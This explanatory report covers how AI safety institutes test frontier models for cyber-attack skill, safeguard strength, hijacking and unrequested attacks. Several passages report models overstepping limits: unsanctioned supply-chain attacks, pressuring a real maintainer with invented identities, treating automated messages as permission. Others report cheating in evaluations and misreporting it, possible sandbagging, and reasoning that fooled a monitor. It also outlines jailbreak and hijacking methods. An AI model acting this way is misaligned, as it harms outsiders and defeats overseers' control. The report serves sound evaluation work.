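| Small network with no cloud services, real users or old equipment | Unclear | There was less to search, but also less to exploit |

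The router error let the models reach protected internal systems directly, without first taking over the outward-facing machines. AISI acknowledged that the models had therefore started from "a position of assumed compromise", although they still had no passwords. So Zero Energy, like the earlier ranges, provides little evidence about breaking in from outside. But the models found and used the error without a hint, after AISI's own review had missed it. Real networks also contain mistakes that nobody has noticed, and few companies can be sure that theirs has none, so this limitation of the test offers them little reassurance.

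The lack of defenders probably matters more. An attack that takes 15 hours, or 42, gives a competent security team time to notice it. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the test does not prove that a model could avoid detection by such a team. In September 2026 the security firm Irregular published its own tests of GPT-6 Astra. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model succeeded in 52 per cent of evasion challenges, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In Irregular's tests, the model made clear gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in network attacks and in finding and exploiting flaws, but it barely improved at evasion, the biggest skill missing from Zero Energy.

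Irregular also reported that GPT-6 Astra made no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which seems to contradict AISI's result for the same model. The most likely explanation is that the two testers define "hardened" differently. Zero Energy was also less hardened in practice than on paper, because of the router error and the missing Windows protections. Results also depend heavily on the choice of network. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 94 per cent of Irregular's simulated network attacks but in none of its runs on Zero Energy.

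AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post. This is a reasonable description of the models' capability, since more effort by the testers could only have brought out more. But it would be wrong to treat the findings as a minimum for attacks on real companies, because most of the conditions in the table made the task easier. AISI also did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker, which might be the more common use.

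Haigh's own estimate falls between these readings. He considered it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. This estimate depends as much on the NCSC's knowledge of ordinary companies as on the test. If many of those companies are less well protected than Zero Energy, a model could do a great deal of damage even if it couldn't break into a hardened network.

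### The cost of a harder test

Zero Energy took five months to design, build and secure, and the first model AISI tested on it solved it. Engadget reported that AISI had expected no model released in 2026 to succeed. AISI must have begun the work by about June, before OpenAI had released either Astra model. Builders of ranges generally face this difficulty because they have to design for models that do not exist yet. A range that is too easy is obsolete by the time it is finished, but if it is too hard, every model fails and the testers learn very little, especially when there are no steps to count.

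Both Astra models got full marks on Zero Energy, unlike GPT-5.6 Sol, but the median time they needed fell from 42.6 hours for one to 15.4 for the other. Time and cost could therefore remain useful measures for a while after success rates stop being informative.

AISI described the progress since April as striking and saw no evidence that it would slow down. Models have clearly improved. In April the best model completed a range with a planted route in 3 of 10 attempts, and by November another model completed a much harder range every time. But the two ranges have no common scale, so these results cannot show how fast the models improved or whether the pace increased. A slowdown also would not show up on a range that the best models always complete.

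Mathur reported that the next version of Zero Energy will have stronger isolation between its parts and two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI can then measure separately how well a model gains access and what it does afterwards. AISI also plans to test models from other companies.

In April, AISI had said that future ranges would include active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but nobody responded to attacks. Adding defenders will make the tests more expensive and harder to compare. Human defenders would have to be on duty for every run, some of which last nearly two days, and they would learn from one run to the next. An AI defender would be cheaper and more consistent, but each result would depend on the quality of both the attacking and the defending model.

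## How do institutes test safeguards, unrequested attacks and open-weight models?

AISI ran Zero Energy with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Institutes also test how hard these safeguards are to bypass when they are on.

### How long do the protections hold?

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it should refuse. Red-teamers, testers who act as attackers, look especially for universal jailbreaks, which work on many harmful requests. A criminal planning a complicated attack needs dozens of answers, so a jailbreak that works on only one request is of little use.

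AISI records how long its red-teamers need to find a universal jailbreak. A simple success rate would not be very informative, because they have always found some way past the safeguards. In its Trends Report, AISI reported that this time rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. But every system it tested was still vulnerable to some kind of bypass, and the quality of protection varied widely, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*.

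The increase helps, since many casual users would give up long before the end of a working day, but it would do less to stop a patient group. Once someone finds a universal jailbreak, others can copy it until the developer blocks it. The measured time also depends on the testers' skill, much as a capability score depends on elicitation.

Automation makes hours of human effort a less useful measure of how strong safeguards are. In February 2026 AISI introduced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool pays mainly for computing and can run it unattended.

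Safeguards are also difficult in cybersecurity because harmful and legitimate requests often look the same. The US centre, then called CAISI, tested the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 with 30 requests, each with a plainly malicious or unauthorised purpose (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). It put the requests to the model directly and then with the most effective of 30 publicly known jailbreaks. It also measured how much relevant detail the answers contained, because a jailbroken model may comply without giving any useful help.

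GLM-5.2 refused most of the openly malicious requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks in which it had to develop an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw. It never refused, even though each task could run to 300 rounds. Security researchers do this kind of work every day, and nothing in the tasks suggested a crime. A high refusal rate on openly malicious requests therefore gives little protection against attackers who hide their motives.

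A developer can block such work anyway, but doing so also affects defenders. Gooding reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the version of GPT-6 Astra OpenAI released in September 2026 reviews and repairs code but refuses to write demonstration exploits. OpenAI planned to relax some of these limits for defenders through a separate access programme.

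### Can hidden instructions take over an agent?

Hidden text in a message can cause an email agent to forward a bank statement, a risk that refusal tests do not cover. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and has built a private test for it, HijackEval. The agent works in a simulated office with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. CAISI hides malicious instructions in this material and checks whether the agent carries out some or all of the attacker's task.

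Some of the attacks come from public sources. CAISI had 31 of these for GLM-5.2. For each combination of model, attacker's task and hiding place, it chose the attack that worked best on practice scenarios, then measured that attack's success on new scenarios. A real attacker could rehearse in the same way. CAISI also has an automated system that keeps searching for new attacks tailored to the model.

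In September 2025 CAISI reported on its tests of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents based on the most secure of them, R1-0528, were on average 12 times as likely as leading US models to follow the malicious instructions. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. The ratio alone does not show how often the R1-0528 agents followed the instructions, because their rate would be 12 per cent if the US models' rate were 1 per cent, but 96 per cent if it were 8 per cent.

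GLM-5.2 did much better in July 2026, when none of the public attacks hijacked it. The automated system needed more attempts to hijack it than the other open-weight models, but fewer than the US closed ones. A perfect score against known attacks can thus hide a weakness that a more persistent attacker would find. The ranking is tentative because CAISI ran the automated test with only one attacker's task, hidden in one place.

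Attacks can also succeed against closed models. Gooding reports that the security company Gray Swan estimated an attack success rate of 8.5 per cent for GPT-6 Astra with its safeguards on, down from 27 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, when the attacker had 15 attempts at each scenario.

An agent's weaknesses may also lie in the software around the model. In July 2025 CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a person's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two ordinary software flaws, which it at first thought attackers could not use. By combining them with a hijacking attack, the team got past the protections about half the time. In certain circumstances, an attacker could have controlled the computer systems the agent could access in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user was logged in. A test of the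 model alone would probably have missed this, because the attack needed both the model's vulnerability to hijacking and the flaws in the product.

### Will a model attack without being asked?

In a hijacking test, an attacker still wants the harm to happen. AISI's newest kind of test covers attacks that nobody requests, such as the restaurant agent cancelling a stranger's booking. It measures propensity, which is what a model tends to do. The tester gives the model a legitimate job, leaves a forbidden shortcut open and counts how often the model takes it, whereas in a capability test the tester tells the model to attack and counts how often it succeeds.

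*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested for unrequested attacks. The model receives a difficult hacking exercise and a list of the systems it is allowed to attack. In most scenarios it also gets a condensed record of earlier attempts, all of which failed. Internet access appears to be on by accident. The forbidden shortcut is a supply-chain attack, in which an intruder puts malicious code into outside software that the target uses. Such an attack could harm the people who maintain that software and anyone else who installs it.

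In this simulation, another language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, makes up the response to every command and plays the outside developers. AISI based the design on recent cases in which agents being tested had attacked real projects, so it had good reason to avoid real targets. It used a language model to write 100 scenarios and ran each one five times, with up to 200 turns per run.

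AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release, with the cyber classifiers off. The model carried out a supply-chain attack in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). These rates include cases where the simulated developer blocked the malicious code, and GPT-5.5 was tested on fewer scenarios than the other two.

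AISI looked more closely at the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had misbehaved most often in early testing. The model asked for permission at least once in 82 per cent of the runs of these scenarios, while the older models never asked. No human was there to answer, and it always received the same automated message telling it to proceed using its best judgement. The model treated this message as permission in 44 per cent of the runs, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

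GPT-6 Astra's attacks on outside targets in these scenarios fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49 when AISI added a sentence stating that anything not listed was out of scope. Much of the behaviour therefore seems to have depended on a gap in the original instructions. But about 8 per cent is still a high rate for something the instructions clearly forbid, especially if a company runs thousands of agents.

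The rates depend heavily on the set-up. Gooding describes an earlier version of the test, in which the behaviour appeared in 60 of 499 runs, or 12 per cent, and in only 2 of 500 when the instructions prohibited internet access. AISI later made the simulation more realistic, and the two versions may have counted slightly different things, so the increase to 29.2 per cent does not show that the model became worse. Many runs ended because the model could not create a false identity before its budget ran out, so the test underestimates how often it would have gone further. A less capable model could therefore look better behaved because it got stuck.

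OpenAI's own tests gave much more favourable results. Gooding reports that in one of them GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. In a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks, monitors raised 34 serious flags for GPT-6 Astra, or about one per 1,600 tasks, and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two sets of results can both be right, because models show a tendency only in particular situations. Most coding tasks have a permitted solution, but AISI wrote scenarios in which the permitted routes had failed. OpenAI's coding simulation probably better reflects everyday use, while AISI's test is more relevant to someone who gives an agent a nearly impossible task and an internet connection.

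The main doubt about AISI's result is that GPT-6 Astra often noticed signs of a simulation. Souly and colleagues think this may have caused some of the attacks, since a model might do things in an exercise that it would not do elsewhere. That explanation is only partly reassuring because, according to Gooding, AISI cautioned that other models had taken unauthorised actions in a real environment after wrongly concluding that it was simulated.

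AISI turned off safeguards that would probably have blocked much of the behaviour, so the test measures the model's own tendencies rather than the risk from the finished product.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

AISI needed OpenAI's cooperation to test GPT-6 Astra without its classifiers, but CAISI could download GLM-5.2 from a public website and run it on servers it rented.

Criminals can do the same, so safeguards do little for these models. A developer's classifiers and monitoring work only while the developer controls access. Someone running the model on a private machine doesn't have to install them and can't be banned. Refusal training is part of the model, but people with access to the weights can often reverse it easily. The developer also cannot withdraw the model once others have copies.

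Tests of an open-weight model's refusals therefore show only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts. In September 2025 CAISI found that DeepSeek's R1-0528 answered 94 per cent of openly malicious requests when the testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8 per cent for the US models. This difference matters more to a company that wants to build a customer service agent on R1-0528 than to a skilled criminal, who could remove the refusals from a stricter model.

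For open-weight models, the more important question is when they will reach a dangerous level of skill. To measure how far they lag behind closed models, AISI looks for an earlier closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. In its July 2026 study, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on narrow tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on narrow tasks. In internal tests of models from January to September 2025, AISI had found lags of 6 to 10 months.

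The open-weight models were also cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, so an attacker could run V4-Pro about 45 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run.

The study found the narrower lag for only two models, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro. It matched them with closed models from before the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026, so it does not show whether open-weight developers can match that jump.

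The British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, a few days before the planned release of the model's weights. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable US models. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, which it completed in full in one of ten attempts.

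Claude Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 steps, which would put Kimi K3 about five months behind. But Opus 4.6 did not complete the attack, and no model did until Mythos Preview in April. If the measure is completing the attack, an open-weight developer caught up in about three months, although one success in ten attempts is weak evidence.

Kimi K3 did worse at developing exploits. The institutes used ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running arbitrary code, while the best models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also reports a clear improvement over GLM-5.2, but no verified solutions in its harder FrontierCyber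 suite. GPT-6 Astra later solved 86 of the 226 challenges in FrontierCyber, according to Gooding.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before attackers get similar models without safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which solved Zero Energy, came out in September 2026. If the lag of 4 to 7 months held, an open-weight model with similar skills would appear between January and April 2027. This is an illustration, not a forecast, since the lag could easily change.

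Defenders may have less time in practice, because many have only the public versions of these models, which refuse some of the work they need. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, the NCSC advised organisations in December to deal with vulnerabilities within hours, and to take old systems offline if they cannot update or monitor them. Better routines might let a company deal with vulnerabilities that quickly, but a hospital that has to replace ten-year-old machines could easily need longer than the whole lag.

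### Do the American tests serve trade rivalry?

CAISI evaluates Chinese models because President Trump's AI Action Plan instructed it to study the leading ones. The table shows some of their cyber scores. CTF-Archive-Diamond and Cybench consist of hacking exercises like AISI's narrow tasks. Scores on different tests are not comparable.

| Chinese model | CAISI's publication | Test | Score | Best US model in the comparison |
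|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | September 2025 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5, 74% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Cybench | 40% | GPT-5, 74% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | May 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 32% | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 39% | GPT-5.5, 71% |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | ExploitBench | 21% | Mythos Preview, 57% |

The American model Claude Opus 4 did not do well on Cybench. CAISI gave it a score of 47 per cent, only slightly above Kimi K2 Thinking. The score for V4-Pro is an estimate from a subset of the tasks.

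To combine results from many tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a method from school examinations that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. On CAISI's scale, 400 points correspond to ten times the odds of success. If a model's rating is d points above a task's difficulty, its chance of solving the task is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4-Pro scored 800, a gap of 460 points. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would therefore succeed about 93 per cent of the time. The ratings cover five fields, from mathematics to hacking, so the gap in hacking alone could differ.

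The publicity around these evaluations gives people reason to suspect that they are meant to help American companies. When CAISI released its first report on DeepSeek, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. The report also compared models' prices, downloads and how often they repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives, which have little to do with whether a model is a cyber risk. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026) reports that a popular thread on the programmers' forum Hacker News called the V4-Pro evaluation a "hit piece" and objected to the choice of tests. Some of the tests are private, so outsiders cannot check them.

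CAISI (2026) stated in its evaluation that it had committed to its tests in advance and not chosen them for their results. Private tests are also well justified because a developer cannot train a model on questions it has never seen. CAISI published findings that favoured the Chinese models, including that V4-Pro was cheaper than a comparable US model on five of seven tests.

This is a reasonable answer to the charge of picking tests after the fact, but it does not settle whether the choice of models and topics reflects American interests, as the Action Plan more or less requires. Some comparisons are also uneven. In the safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, the US models had the filters used in their public versions, but CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers instead of using Z.ai's service. CAISI acknowledged that Z.ai's service might have given different results.

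The best reason to trust the main cyber findings is that others have reached similar ones. UK AISI, using its own tasks, also placed GLM-5.2 level with Claude Opus 4.6. Estimates for V4-Pro differ more. They place it about two months behind the leading models on DeepSeek's own choice of tests, five months behind on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, and eight months behind across CAISI's five fields. These estimates do not necessarily conflict, because a model can be closer to the leading models in one skill than in another, but a politician or company could quote whichever suited its case.

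## How far can the test results be trusted?

A model looks more dangerous than it is if the testers overlook a shortcut to the answer, and less dangerous if the token budget runs out early. Luck can skew the result either way, and it is the first thing to check because testers usually run a model on a range only about ten times.

### Ten runs are few

Between April and May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview's observed success rate on The Last Ones rose from 3 of 10 attempts to 6 of 10 with the newer checkpoint, but the difference could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 45 per cent would get exactly three successes in ten attempts about 17 per cent of the time, and exactly six about 16 per cent of the time.

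A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the data reasonably well. For small samples, statisticians often use the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs, and z is 1.96 for a 95 per cent interval. For 3 successes in 10 runs, the formula gives (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. For 6 successes in 10 runs, it gives (0.792 ± 0.359) / 1.384, or about 31 to 83 per cent.

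Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real, so it is better to compare the results directly. If the two checkpoints were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would still split six to three or more unevenly about 37 per cent of the time, so these results alone do not prove that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint probably is better, because it also completed Cooling Tower, where the earlier one had failed.

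Testers would need about 40 runs of each model to reliably tell a true rate of 30 per cent from one of 60 per cent. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy was $168 per run, and at that rate 40 runs would cost less than $7,000. Time is more likely to be the main obstacle if testers have only a few days with a model.

Small samples are less of a problem when the difference is extreme. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs are consistent with a true success rate of about 76 to 100 per cent. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the same range. Even if it had made only five attempts, the chance of two equally good models differing this completely would be less than 1 in 6,000. But Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere from 2 to 40 per cent.

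UK AISI and CAISI put 95 per cent confidence intervals on their chart of Kimi K3's exploit-development scores. According to AISI's list of its work, it has also released optstop, a tool that keeps running a test where the uncertainty is high and stops where the estimate is precise enough. But these intervals cover only chance variation between runs, so even a thousand runs on The Last Ones would provide little evidence of how a model would perform on a different network.

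### When a model breaks the rules

In July 2026, AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examined how often models try to get the answer by forbidden means. It defines cheating as any action outside the task's scope or against its rules that the model takes as a shortcut to the goal. The label does not imply that the model intended to deceive.

All five models in the analysis attempted it without any prompting to do so. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

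| Model | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

GPT-5.4's figure comes from 67 of 475 runs, which gives a confidence interval of about 11 to 17 per cent. If the other models had a similar number of runs, the gap between the top and bottom of the table is probably real, but the order of the three OpenAI models could be due to chance. More capable models did not consistently cheat more or less often. AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence on how often it cheats.

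These rates are minimums, because AISI used another language model to search the records for rule-breaking and it may have missed some cases. Asking the models would not have worked much better, since they did not consistently acknowledge what they had done and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was also a poor guide. According to The Decoder, Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for the action in 87 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning gave no sign of it in 40 per cent. In other cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

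Testers then have to decide how to score these runs. Suppose a model makes 100 attempts, of which 50 succeed honestly and 10 reach the answer by cheating. Its success rate is 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 56 per cent if the testers leave those runs out, and 60 per cent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure makes the model look less capable than it is if it could have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with a skill it did not use. Leaving the runs out can make the model look more capable than it is if it cheats mostly on hard tasks, because those tasks drop out of the average.

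The choice matters far more for time horizons. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. The model's 50 per cent horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which it detected cheating.

| Treatment of cheating | 50 per cent time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
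| Failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | More than 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. A ten-point change in success rates would not normally have such a large effect. For the invented model described earlier, it would lengthen the horizon by only about half. But the cheating affected several of the long tasks that determine where the curve crosses 50 per cent, and excluding it left METR with no data on those tasks. Only five of METR's 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder. METR did not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals based partly on other evidence, including scores that OpenAI had shared.

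AISI has people read the records of the runs behind its published capability results to check that cheating has not inflated the scores. As far as AISI knows, none of those results includes successful cheating. This review is a good safeguard against obvious cheating, but readers can miss subtler cases. It is also slow, since a single run can last hundreds of rounds, and testers under pressure to report before a release may not have time to do it well.

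### Weak set-ups and models that recognise a test

A model that completes a task without cheating can do at least that task, so *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes demonstrated capabilities as a lower bound. Poor elicitation makes a model look less dangerous than it is. AISI gained nearly 10 percentage points by improving one scaffold, and testers in a hurry could easily miss a gain like that.

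AISI has published a protocol for elicitation experiments and a template for arguing that a system lacks offensive cyber capabilities. Such an argument depends on how hard the testers tried to bring out the system's capabilities. They can never prove that no other set-up would get more out of it, so it is more useful to ask whether they tried at least as hard as a likely attacker would. Testers can meet that standard more easily when the likely attacker is a lone fraudster than when it is a foreign intelligence agency with months to prepare.

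More effort might not help if a model fails on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has compared ten methods of detecting it. A model would have to recognise tests to sandbag only in them, and some agents probably can. In April 2026 AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, a closed environment for running untrusted software. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. METR also saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment. Neither finding shows that a model has lowered its hacking score on purpose.

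Most of the recent evidence on test awareness concerns how models behave rather than what they can do. Test awareness can make a model look safer than it is, if it behaves well because it detects a test, or more dangerous than it would be outside the test, if it attacks because it treats the situation as simulated.

The second explanation seemed to fit some incidents that Anthropic investigated in 2026. Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises built by an outside contractor. The models were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. In July, Anthropic reported that Claude had apparently taken the real targets for part of the simulation. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation as too strong because it relied on what the models had written about their own beliefs.

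To test the explanation, Anthropic restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the record and changed the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. AISI got an even more worrying result from similar experiments on a separate incident in its own tests. It repeatedly edited the model's summary of its earlier work to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall, according to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*.

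The results of the two experiments differ on whether any evidence would have been enough, perhaps because the tasks and edits were different. Both are evidence against the idea that Mythos 5 attacked only because the set-up had fooled it. AISI calls the behaviour motivated reasoning, meaning that the model's reasoning favours conclusions that let it carry on with the task.

The problem seems to be much worse in Mythos 5 than in other models. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 launched the attack in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident, against 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. In a different simulation, based on the contractor's exercises, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time.

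Anthropic is cautious about that improvement. The newer models took harmful actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. Testers therefore cannot easily use a simulation to distinguish a model that correctly recognises a test from one that would also call the real internet a simulation. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not led it to expect misconduct this severe. It had never tried an exercise with no permitted solution that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality.

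Biased reasoning also affects the tools testers use to find misconduct. Anthropic tried one type of monitor that reads a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. It would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing was real.

### From a simulated network to a real company

Even with a large sample, good elicitation and no cheating, the result still describes a simulated network. The differences between that network and a real company can make a model look more or less dangerous than it is. The largest known difference on AISI's ranges is that they have no defenders, which makes a model look more dangerous.

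The size of the effect depends on how quickly defenders notice an intruder. Suppose a security team has a 5 per cent chance of detecting and stopping the attack in each hour. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would escape detection with probability 0.95^15.4, or about 45 per cent. For GPT-6 Astra's 42.6 hours, the probability would be about 11 per cent. Both models had perfect scores on the range, but GPT-6.2 Astra would succeed about four times as often against this team. Real detection rates vary with the company and with how quietly the model works, and AISI has not measured either for these attacks.

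Reports of real attacks are a partial check on test results. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions recent AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a British government department. These reports show that attackers use AI against well-known targets, but not whether the attackers would have failed without it. The public also rarely hears about attacks that fail.

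Tests of agents working alone also leave out the help a model gives to a human attacker, so they make the model look less dangerous than it is. Measuring that help requires a controlled study in which people attempt the same simulated attack with or without the model. Researchers would have to assign volunteers to the two groups at random, because people who choose to use AI may already be better at hacking.

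What the study measures depends on which tools the group without the model gets. If its members have only a search engine, the study measures how much the new model helps compared with no AI at all. If they have a good open-weight model, it measures how much the new model adds to what criminals can already get. The second comparison is usually more useful for deciding whether to release the model, and it will usually show a smaller effect.

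The researchers would also have to choose which kind of attacker to study. A model might help beginners a lot and professionals very little, or the reverse if beginners cannot tell when its advice is wrong. They would need to train the volunteers to use the model, since results from an unpractised group would understate its value. And they would have to decide whether to leave its safeguards on, which would measure the risk from the public product, or turn them off, which would come closer to measuring the risk from a stolen model or from an open-weight one whose safeguards someone has removed.

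Such a study would need about 160 volunteers, 80 in each group, to reliably detect the difference if 20 per cent of the first group and 40 per cent of the second were expected to complete the attack. At three days each, that is 480 days of work for one level of skill and one model. Scoring partial progress would somewhat reduce the number of volunteers needed. But a study of GPT-6 Astra that began on its release in September 2026 could easily have been unfinished in mid-November, when AISI was already testing the model's successor.

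### When a test does harm

In late July 2026, one of AISI's tests affected outsiders. To compare a new cyber range with an existing one, AISI ran seven models on them 122 times in total. It had deliberately allowed internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July.

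In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI's investigation has found no real-world harm. But AISI acknowledged that in several cases, whether an agent succeeded had depended on how vigilant individual people were, not on any technical barrier.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in 9 of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent). These rates are uncertain because the numbers are small, and even more so because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and agents in later runs found and used them.

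AISI had left the sandbox's internet connection open on purpose, so the agents did not break out. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude wrongly that the task had no permitted solution. The error only partly explains the agents' behavior, because they behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed. Nobody had told them to leave outside people alone, an instruction that had seemed unnecessary with earlier models.

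AISI's security staff stopped all the runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July. However, the first actions took place on 25 July, and the alert came from general network monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the test. AISI then began checking its older records and had scanned around 40,000 when it published its findings, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

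Other testers had similar failures that summer, including in the contractor's exercises with Claude, an OpenAI evaluation in which agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and a test of a Meta model.

Testers have good reason to allow internet access, because a human attacker would download tools and look up known flaws, and a model that can do neither may look less dangerous than it is. But access also lets the model search for the test's solution, which can make it look more capable than it is, and lets it reach people who never agreed to take part.

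AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. By 1 October it had added tighter controls on internet access, live monitoring and checks on test design, and could resume most of its testing, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Testers must now justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default. Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run its future evaluations without internet access. Zero Energy, at least, had none.

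Each precaution has a drawback. Stopping an agent halfway through a forbidden action prevents possible harm, but the testers do not learn how far it would have got. Local copies of common tools are safer than an open connection, but the testers have to guess in advance which tools a model will try to use. Pauses in testing leave gaps in what institutes know about new models. Anthropic also suspended some external cyber evaluations after the incidents, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

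The safest option is to simulate everything, as AISI did with a tool called Petri when it tested GPT-6 Astra for unrequested attacks (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). Simulation works well for counting what a model attempts, but it is much less useful for measuring whether an attack would succeed, because a language model invents the attack's results. A cyber range measures this better because it runs real software, but it needs containment that a capable agent cannot escape. AISI's SandboxEscapeBench benchmark measures whether agents can break out of such containment.

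## What gives an institute the right to test a model?

UK AISI could test GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026 because OpenAI gave it a pre-release version, although no law required it to. American developers also share models with CAISSI voluntarily, and since June 2026 a presidential order has invited them to show their most capable models to US security agencies. Of the main testing bodies, only the EU AI Office can demand a model and punish a refusal. Some members of Congress want to give a US agency a similar power, and one of their bills would go further than the European law. The table compares these arrangements.

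| | Agreement (UK AISI, CAISSI) | US executive order | EU AI Act | American AI Security Act (a bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is tested | Developers that have agreed to it | Developers that choose to take part, with models above a secret level of hacking skill | Developers that offer a general-purpose model in the EU | Developers of "covered foundation models" |
| When | By arrangement, often before release | Up to 30 days before the first outside partners get the model | Mainly once the model is on the market | Before first release and after major changes |
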